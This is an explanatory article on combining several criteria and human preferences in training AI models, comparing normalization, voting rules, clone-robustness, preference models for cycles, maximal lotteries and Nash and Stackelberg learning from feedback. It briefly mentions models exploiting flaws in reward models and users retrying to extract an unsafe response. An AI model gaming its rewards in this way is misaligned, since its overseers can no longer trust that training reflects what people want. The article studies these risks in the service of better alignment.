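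They therefore adopted a method from *GDPO* (2026), a paper by NVIDIA. The method normalizes each reward separately across the group of responses to a prompt, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then adds the normalized rewards together.

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within a group of responses puts the rewards on similar scales, but the trade-off between them then depends on how much the responses in that group differ. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 false claims and 100 words. With equal weights, one false claim lowers the total reward as much as 200 extra words. If the standard deviation for false claims is 2 instead, one false claim lowers it only as much as 50 extra words.

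If a group contains two responses, the better one on each criterion gets the same positive value however large its lead, and the other gets the negative of that value. Adding these values with equal weights is the same as counting the criteria on which each response is better, so the jet-lag cycle returns. Larger groups reduce this effect, but adding a response can still change how much a gain on one criterion counts against a loss on another, which can reverse the order of two other responses.

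*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates the mean and standard deviation over a whole training batch. It also makes the combination depend on the prompt and adds a veto to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards. A veto that depends only on the response itself does not create cycles, but someone has to decide what triggers it.

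Correlated criteria can change the effective weights too. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that a weighted sum double-counts whatever two rewards have in common. By their formula, if helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.8 and brevity is unrelated to both, equal weights act like weights of about 36%, 36% and 27%. Their correction removes the correlation before adding the rewards, but it can give a reward a negative weight. In a mathematics test with two nearly identical rewards, it pushed down the reward with the smaller weight.

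### Priority orders

A strict priority order also always gives a ranking, and it avoids exchange rates because a lower criterion counts only in ties.

In the jet-lag example, no two responses tie on any criterion, so the first criterion decides everything. A wins if helpfulness comes first, B if honesty does and C if brevity does. Even a large advantage on a lower criterion cannot make up for a tiny loss on the first, which is hard to defend when the first criterion is measured on a fine scale.

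A strict priority order is easier to defend when the top criterion has only a few clear levels. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, asked annotators to compare answers to questions that had a known solution. The guidelines put correctness first. Length, fluency, politeness and formatting counted only if the answers were tied on correctness and on how they handled any hint in the prompt. Annotators could call the answers equally good, and did so in 36.5% of comparisons. They could also see the reference answer, so "equally correct" usually had a clear meaning.

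*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) collected conversations for training AI assistants. Its guidelines for volunteers put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" but do not rank one above the other. An annotator who finds one response more accurate and the other more helpful must still decide how to weigh accuracy against helpfulness.

### When small differences count as ties

An annotator comparing open-ended responses may treat two as tied when their difference in correctness seems too small to matter. This can bring the cycle back with only two criteria, whereas a cycle based on counting criteria needs at least three.

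Suppose responses A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 for correctness, and C is the shortest and A the longest. When two responses differ by only 1 in correctness, the annotator ignores the difference and picks the shorter one.

| Comparison | Gap in correctness | Deciding criterion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | Brevity | B |
| B against C | 1 | Brevity | C |
| A against C | 2 | Correctness | A |

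So B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. This cycle arises because "close enough to ignore" is not transitive. A is close to B and B is close to C, but A is not close to C. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. He thought it especially attractive when the main criterion is unreliable. For example, an employer might ignore IQ differences of up to three points and hire the more experienced candidate.

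Tversky designed his experiments with gambles and college applicants around this rule. One participant said he took the larger prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In the applicant experiment, the rule predicted that 30.2% of triples would be cyclic, compared with the 30.7% observed among the selected students. But Tversky had told the students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might be unreliable, which may have encouraged them to use the rule.

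A developer can keep some tolerance without allowing cycles by sorting responses into fixed bands. If a score of 3 is "high" and scores of 1 and 2 are "low", A comes first and C beats B on brevity, so the ranking is A, C, B. If 2 also counts as "high", B beats A on brevity and the ranking is B, A, C. Neither ranking has a cycle, but the winner depends on where the developer sets the boundary between the bands.

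### Three voting rules and one cycle

A developer who has only rankings can use a voting rule, although Arrow's theorem implies that every such rule violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, four of the 23 voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

The Borda rule ranks options by their total votes across all comparisons. Here it puts C first, B second and A third, the same order as ordinary reward training. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable options over ones with strong support from a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards bland options, but a developer who chooses Borda openly can at least explain the choice.

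The Copeland rule, which ranks options by their number of majority wins, leaves all three tied. This happens whenever the only options are three that form a cycle, so Copeland always needs a tie-breaker in that case.

Ranked pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, processes the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept.

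1. C beats A by 15 to 8, so the rule keeps this result.
2. B beats C by 13 to 10, so the rule keeps this too.
3. A beats B by 12 to 11, but this would complete the cycle, so the rule drops it.

The ranking is B, C, A. Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) describe a way to defend such a winner in *The River Method*. The 12 voters who prefer A to B can object to B, but larger majorities prefer B to C and C to A. These majorities form a chain from B to A, and each link is at least as strong as the objection.

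The defence is less convincing when the majorities are nearly equal. If the two CBA voters ranked the options CAB instead, A would beat B by 14 to 9. Ranked pairs would then drop B's win over C, and C would win. These two voters could therefore get their favourite by misreporting their second and third choices.

Ranked pairs is of little help when the voters are a few criteria. In the jet-lag example, every majority is 2 to 1, so a tie-breaker decides which result to drop. A cycle of three responses can have a single smallest majority only if there are at least seven criteria. Each criterion can support at most two of the three results in the cycle, so seven criteria can supply 14 votes, enough for majorities of 5, 5 and 4. Five criteria can supply only 10 votes, and the smallest suitable majorities, 4, 4 and 3, need 11.

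The method is better suited to large groups of annotators. *OpenAssistant Conversations* used it to merge several people's rankings of the same responses before training a preference model. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also describes it as a way to rank AI systems. The method always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but the merged ranking no longer shows whether there was a cycle.

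### Adding a near-copy

Near-copies can change the result of a vote as well as a reward model's ranking. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) notes that people can easily create them deliberately by copying responses or whole models and changing them slightly. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of one of the options the 23 voters are ranking, and every voter ranks the copy directly below the original.

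| Options | Borda winner | Copeland winner | Ranked pairs winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | C | Three-way tie | B |
| With a copy of A | A | A and C tie | B |
| With a copy of B | B | A and B tie | B |
| With a copy of C | C | B and C tie | B |

Under Borda, whichever option is copied wins, because it gains 23 votes from the comparison with its copy. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore submit a second, slightly worse version of it. Ranked pairs is independent of clones, so adding such copies cannot change which original answer wins.

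Adding a copy can change the Borda winner even if the copy is no worse than the original. If the voters split evenly between B and its copy, each gets 35.5 votes and C gets 35. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) requires more than a stable winner. Adding a near-copy should hardly change any response's reward, a condition that standard reward training does not meet.

Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives a response less weight if many others are similar to it. If B and its equally good copy each count half, C again has the best average win rate, at 54% against 52% for B. The result then depends on how similarity is measured. The correction's guarantee also assumes that people have similar preferences for similar responses, so it does not cover the slightly worse copies in the table.

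### Adding a worse response

Options outside the top cycle don't affect the ranked pairs winner, but some inferior options can. Döring and colleagues prove that adding an option can change the winner even when every voter considers the new option worse than an existing one. In the following example with 13 voters, P′ is a worse version of P, but two voters rank R between them, so P′ is not a clone of P.

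| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | R | P | P′ | Q |
| 4 | P | P′ | Q | R |
| 2 | Q | R | P | P′ |
| 2 | Q | P | R | P′ |

Without P′, P beats Q by 9 to 4, Q beats R by 8 to 5, and R beats P by 7 to 6. Ranked pairs drops the last result, so P wins.

With P′ added, the rule first keeps P's unanimous win over P′. It then keeps P over Q, P′ over Q, and R over P′, each by 9 to 4. It drops Q's win over R, which would now complete a cycle because R beats P′ and P′ beats Q. It then keeps R's win over P, so adding a response that every voter considers worse than P makes P lose to R.

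Döring and colleagues propose River, which works like ranked pairs but also skips a result if the losing option has already lost in a result it has kept. P has already beaten P′, so River skips R's win over P′. It then keeps Q's win over R, and P wins with or without P′. For the 23 voters, River gives the same winner as ranked pairs. It still overrules a majority, and with only three criteria it still needs a tie-breaker.

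### Reporting a shortlist

A developer can report the whole top cycle as a shortlist, as *Beyond Arrow* recommends for benchmarks, and leave the choice of a winner to another person or rule. The shortlist may include every response, as it does in the jet-lag example, where it contains all three. In the model with Ana, Ben and Cara, chains of majority votes connect every possible response to every other, so the top cycle would contain them all. The shortlist can also include a response that is worse than another on every criterion, as in the earlier four-response example.

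Döring and colleagues describe a narrower alternative, Split Cycle, which removes the smallest majority or majorities in every cycle and shortlists all the responses that are then unbeaten. For the 23 voters, the shortlist is only B. In the four-response example, C's unanimous win over D stands, so the shortlist is A, B and C. In the jet-lag example, the majorities are equal, so the shortlist is still all three responses.

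A system does not always have to choose one answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it could select several that represent people's preferences and present them as a list. This could work for a question with several defensible answers. It would suit the jet-lag question less well, because a list of all three responses would lose the brevity of the short one.

### Fixing or randomising the agenda

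A developer who compares responses in sequence can fix the order before anyone sees the responses. This stops an organiser from choosing an order that favours a particular response, but the last response to enter still wins in the jet-lag example. People who can submit responses and know the order therefore have a reason to try to enter theirs late.

Drawing the order at random after all responses are in removes that incentive. Each jet-lag response then wins with probability one-third. The same is true for the 23 voters, even though the majorities range from 12–11 to 15–8, because an agenda uses only the winner of each comparison.

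Near-copies still affect the odds when the agenda is random. If someone adds the slightly worse copy of B, A's chance of winning rises from one-third to five-twelfths, because A beats both versions, and C's falls to one-quarter. B and its copy together have a one-third chance, the same as B had alone. A random agenda also doesn't guarantee a reasonable choice. In the four-response example, it selects D one time in twelve, although C is better than D on every criterion.

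The developer can avoid selecting D by comparing all pairs first, removing any response that is worse than another on every criterion, and picking the winner at random from the rest. The developer must also decide how likely each remaining response is to be picked. Equal chances are simple but again ignore the sizes of the majorities, whereas maximal lotteries use those sizes to calculate the chances.

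## Can a model be trained without breaking the cycle?

A model that scores pairs of responses, instead of giving each response a single score, can represent every majority preference in a cycle. The developer must still decide what the language model should write.

The simplest pair model is a language model that reads the prompt with both responses and predicts which one people prefer. It can represent any cycle, but comparing ten responses takes 45 predictions instead of ten scores. Like an AI judge, it can have position bias.

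### Giving each response a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with their General Preference Model. It reads each response once, together with the prompt, and gives it a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a score. A fixed formula then compares the vectors. With two numbers per response, the score for X over Y is

s(X, Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

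and the chance that someone prefers X to Y is 1/(1 + e^−s). The score is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping X and Y only reverses its sign. The order in which the model receives the responses therefore has no effect.

These vectors represent the jet-lag cycle:

| Response | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score for A over B is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87. For B over C it is (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87, and for C over A it is (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. Each of these preferences therefore has a 70% chance. The model can also multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 0.8 would lower each chance to the two-thirds in the example.

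If we draw the vectors as arrows, X beats Y when the shorter turn from X to Y is anticlockwise. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle, while arrows that all lie within one half of the circle form a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where the second number is always 1, which reduces the formula to x₁ − y₁. Vectors with more numbers can represent more complicated patterns, and Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are enough for any pattern of scores among n responses.

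### A test on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues compared the General Preference Model with a Bradley–Terry reward model on four sets of cycles built from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, each with between 216 and 363 examples. The Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while the General Preference Model predicted 100% correctly in all four sets.

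Much of this gap follows from the theory. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, which can match at most two of the three links in a cycle, so its accuracy could not exceed 66.7% if the test covered the links equally. The test and training comparisons also came from the same dataset, though the pairs differed. The result shows that the new model can represent a cycle, but it is weak evidence that the model would recognise one on an unfamiliar prompt.

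These are also not majority cycles, because the researchers changed the deciding criterion from pair to pair. A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness, regardless of the other criteria. In one of their examples, honesty decides two of the comparisons and helpfulness decides the third, and two criteria can never produce a majority cycle. The researchers searched for responses whose ratings fitted such a pattern, so the datasets don't show how often cycles occur.

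The model's average score on RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, also rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. Each item has one preferred and one rejected response, which could also be ranked correctly by giving each response a single score, so the improvement doesn't show that the test contained cycles.

The results were more mixed when Zhang and colleagues used the preference models to train language models. In all twelve comparisons on AlpacaEval, the General Preference Model led to a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry, but also to longer responses. After adjustment for length, its win rate was higher in only two.

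### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Vectors of two numbers cannot represent a response that beats every response in a cycle, such as the earlier response D, which came second on every criterion. D can beat only responses whose arrows lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from its own, and three arrows within one half-circle cannot form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that vectors of four or more numbers can represent some of these cases, but that no fixed number of entries is enough for every cycle.

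Its Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary reward to the vectors:

s(X, Y) = r(X) − r(Y) + c(X, Y)

Here c is the General Preference Model's score. If the vectors have length 1 and the prompt factor is 1, c lies between −1 and 1. Giving D a reward of 2 and the other three responses a reward of 0 then makes D beat all three, while the cycle among them remains.

Suppose the scores are 1.5 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. To separate the ranking from the cycle, we can set each response's reward to its average score against all three responses, counting 0 against itself. This gives A a reward of 0.4 and B and C −0.2 each. The reward differences account for 0.6, 0 and −0.6 of the three scores, which leaves 0.9 in each comparison. A is the strongest response on average, but the preferences also contain a cycle that no ranking can explain.

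The researchers tested the hybrid on prompts with a three-response cycle and a fourth response that beat all three. Accuracy first rose to about 75%, the level expected from a model that ranks the fourth response first but guesses within the cycle. The hybrid reached this stage faster than a General Preference Model with four numbers and had higher final accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a newer general test, it scored 57.6% with a small base model, against 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With a larger base model, it scored 71.0%, against 70.1% for both of the others.

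In practice, the ranking and the cyclic part are not fully separate. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51). When the vectors lean in one direction, comparing responses with them favours some responses over others, just as a reward does. The researchers accept that the cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking, so its size is not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

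### Maximal lotteries

Knowing all the pairwise preferences still doesn't settle which response to give. Every deterministic rule has to overrule a majority when the cycle is at the top, but a maximal lottery can give each response a probability instead. Let M(X, Y) be the number of voters who favour X over Y minus the number who favour Y over X. A lottery that chooses X with probability p(X) is maximal if, for every option Y,

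Σ p(X) M(X, Y) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over all options X. No rival then beats the lottery on average.

In the jet-lag example, every majority has a margin of 1. If a, b and c are the probabilities of the three responses, the conditions are:

- Against A: c − b ≥ 0
- Against B: a − c ≥ 0
- Against C: b − a ≥ 0

Together they require c ≥ b ≥ a ≥ c, so each response must have a probability of one-third.

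When three options form a majority cycle, the maximal lottery gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the earlier 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3, and C beat A by 7, so the lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. B is the most likely choice because the margin between A and C is the largest. C is the least likely, although it would come first under Borda and ordinary reward training.

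A maximal lottery also avoids some faults of a random agenda. In the four-response example, it never selects D and selects each of the other three with probability one-third. Adding a slightly worse copy of B to the jet-lag responses doesn't change these probabilities, since the copy is never selected. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that this is the only probabilistic rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions.

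### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write too many responses for anyone to list the majority preference between every pair. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the lottery through the same kind of game that Ma and colleagues use to evaluate AI systems. Two models answer the same prompt, and each model's objective is to maximise the chance that people prefer its response. *Jackpot!* proves that the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

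In practice, one model can be trained against its own responses. Suppose it writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Against this mixture, A wins 52% of the time, B 45% and C 53%, counting a response as winning half the time against itself. Training therefore increases C's share the most. Once C is common, B does better because it beats C, and as B becomes common, training favours A because A beats B.

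The probabilities can keep circling in this way while their average over many rounds approaches one-third each. Zhang and colleagues prove that their version, General Preference Optimization, converges in this average sense. A developer who deploys only the final model needs a stronger guarantee, which *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* says some newer methods provide.

Without a drift penalty, the equilibrium gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if one exists. If there is no such winner and no two responses tie, every response loses to at least one other, so the equilibrium must mix some of them, as Liu, Long and colleagues also prove.

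*Jackpot!* tests this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name its favourite colour. The researchers simulated people with known rankings and drew 2,048 comparisons for each experiment. With the five people from the earlier red and blue example, the model trained with ordinary RLHF named red almost every time, while the model trained with the method based on maximal lotteries named blue, the Condorcet winner. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF result changed to blue and the lottery result remained blue.

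When three people's rankings formed a cycle, the lottery method chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF chose green every time. In theory the three colours should have had equal rewards, but random variation in the data and training probably gave green a small lead, which further training enlarged. With about 683 comparisons per pair, the sampling error in each majority is nearly two percentage points. The experiment shows that a trained model can behave as the theory predicts when the answers are single words, but it didn't use real annotators or full-length responses.

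### Keeping the criteria separate

Choosing a maximal lottery assumes that people judge a mixture by its average win rate. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) questions this assumption with an example of two driving policies, one designed for comfort and one for speed. In overall comparisons, 60% of people prefer the comfortable policy, so it is the maximal lottery. But a majority prefer an even mixture of the two to either policy alone, because the mixture does acceptably well on both criteria.

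In their solution, the Blackwell winner, the developer specifies which combinations of win rates across the criteria are acceptable. An algorithm then looks for the mixture whose win rates stay as close as possible to that target, whatever the mixture is compared with.

Suppose the comfortable policy wins 70% of comparisons with the fast one on comfort and 30% on speed, and the target is at least 40% on each criterion against either policy. The comfortable policy alone misses the target because it gets only 30% on speed against the fast one, and the fast policy alone misses it because it gets only 30% on comfort against the comfortable one. An even mixture is the only mixture of the two that reaches the target. Against either policy, half of its comparisons are with an identical policy, which counts as 50%, and the other half give 30% or 70% depending on the criterion, so it averages 40%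 on one criterion and 60% on the other.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated cars. Fifty people compared five policies overall and on five criteria, including speed, predictability and collision risk. One policy, C, beat all the others overall, so there was no cycle at the top. The researchers then calculated two mixtures, using two target sets they had chosen before collecting the data. They asked 41 people to compare these mixtures with the original policies. One mixture beat C with 66% of the votes (p = 0.03), but C beat the other with 71%.

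This is modest evidence that a mixture can beat the overall winner. The researchers hypothesized that at least one of the two mixtures would do so, and a simple correction for having two chances raises the p-value to about 0.06. The mixtures had opposite results, which shows how much the outcome depends on the target. Bhatia and colleagues leave the choice of target to the designer.

The finding may not carry over to language models. The simulated car drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so on a longer drive people could see several behaviours combined. Someone who asks a language model a question usually sees one response. If that response does well on one criterion and badly on another, the user doesn't benefit from the other responses the model might have written. A single response that balances the criteria would be closer to what people liked about the mixed driving.

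### Answering the first response

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that people will prefer. The Leader anticipates this and chooses the response that will lose by the smallest margin. One language model can play both roles, and it is told to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower.

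Without drift penalties, neither player needs to randomise. Among the 23 voters, A's worst result is 8 votes (against C), B's is 11 (against A) and C's is 10 (against B). The Leader therefore chooses B, which is also the winner under ranked pairs, an ordinary deterministic rule that overrules the smallest majority in the cycle. That majority prefers A to B, so the Follower answers with A.

This makes order matter again. If the Follower also revises its own answers, it replaces A with C, then C with B, and the cycle restarts. A developer who shows only the final answer would give the user B after no revisions, A after one and C after two. Choosing the number of revisions is therefore a form of agenda-setting, even though a majority prefers each new answer to the one it replaces.

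Order does less harm if users see each response and can stop when they like one, because the user then makes the final choice and the order affects only how long they have to look. Suppose the three types of annotator in the cycle are equally common and a user ranks A first. If each response is drawn independently from the equal lottery, the chance of seeing A is 56% after two responses and 70% after three. If the Leader starts at random and the Follower moves around the cycle, the chances are 67% and 100%.

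In an experiment with a small language model, the researchers estimated preferences from HelpSteer2 and used a preference model to compare the trained systems. The Follower's responses won 60.5% of comparisons with the Leader's and 59.4% with those from Nash learning. The Leader and Nash learning were almost tied. The Follower had the advantage of a second attempt, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, since when the Nash-trained model was asked to improve its own answers, the new versions beat the originals only 49.3% of the time.

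In a larger test, the Follower did better than the Leader on judged preference but worse at following instructions. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.6%, against 35.0% for the Leader. On IFEval, which checks whether a response follows precise instructions, the Follower scored 61.9% and the Leader 71.7%. Judges may therefore prefer a second response even when it fails to do what the user asked.

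### More comparisons and more room for error

Pair models can need more data than models that give single scores, because without assumptions about the pattern of preferences, either option in any pair could win. For the Blackwell winner, Bhatia and colleagues show that the required number of comparisons grows with the number of criteria and the square of the number of options. Halving the acceptable error roughly quadruples the number of comparisons required.

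The usual reply is that a neural network can learn from similar prompts, so nobody has to label every pair. The General Preference Model also calculates only one vector per response, so it needs little computation. But most preference datasets cannot show a cycle, so a model trained on them would have to infer cycles from comparisons of different responses to different prompts. Developers would have little data to check those inferences.

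A small estimation error can also create a false cycle. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 51% prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. If the model estimates the last figure as 49%, it finds a cycle, and the maximal lottery, which would otherwise always choose A, gives A and C about 48% each and B about 5%.

The practical harm in this case is small, because C is almost as popular as A and the mistaken lottery still wins about 49% of comparisons with A. Bhatia and colleagues cite a general result by Miroslav Dudík and colleagues that explains why. Errors in the estimated preferences may change the lottery's probabilities sharply, but they lower its worst win rate by at most twice the largest error.

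That guarantee is less reassuring for a language model, because nobody can check every response it might write to find the largest error. Training also pushes the language model towards responses that the preference model overrates. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) use a Stackelberg game to look for such errors before they do harm. The Follower writes responses that make several preference models disagree, and the Leader tries to prevent this. People can then label the comparisons on which the models disagree most.

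In small experiments with an artificial source of true preferences, this search produced more comparisons with high disagreement that the preference models got wrong. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the search would miss cases where the models agree on a wrong answer, which may also happen. Ordinary reward models have the same weakness, so it is a reason to check any preference model rather than to return to single scores.

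### Leaving honesty or safety to chance

An equal lottery over the jet-lag responses would give a third of users response A, which presents weak evidence as certain. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* warns that randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Someone who asks the same question twice may get conflicting advice, and someone who wants an unsafe response can keep asking. If the model gives an unsafe response 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one.

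One reply is that language models already choose their responses partly at random, and ordinary reward training leaves tied responses with the starting model's odds. In a maximal lottery, the odds at least depend on the votes. Choosing one response for everyone can also be worse than a lottery, since a developer who settled on A would give every user the overconfident advice.

This defence of a lottery is reasonable when the responses differ in taste and all are acceptable. It is weaker when one criterion sets a minimum standard. If helpfulness and brevity outvote honesty, the lottery counts that majority like any other, so it can select a misleading response that wins enough comparisons. Drawing one response per prompt and reusing it would make the answers consistent, but every user who enters that prompt might then get the misleading one.

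A developer can instead exclude unacceptable responses before calculating the lottery. If A is unacceptable, only B and C remain, so there is no cycle. B gets all the probability because it beats C on helpfulness and honesty.

The target set for a Blackwell winner can have a similar effect. If the mixture must win at least 50% of honesty comparisons against every rival, it must be entirely B, because A and C both lose to B on honesty. A target of 40% would still require B at least 80% of the time. The developer must then decide whether using A or C up to 20% of the time is acceptable for this kind of question, a judgment that can't be derived from the majorities or their margins.
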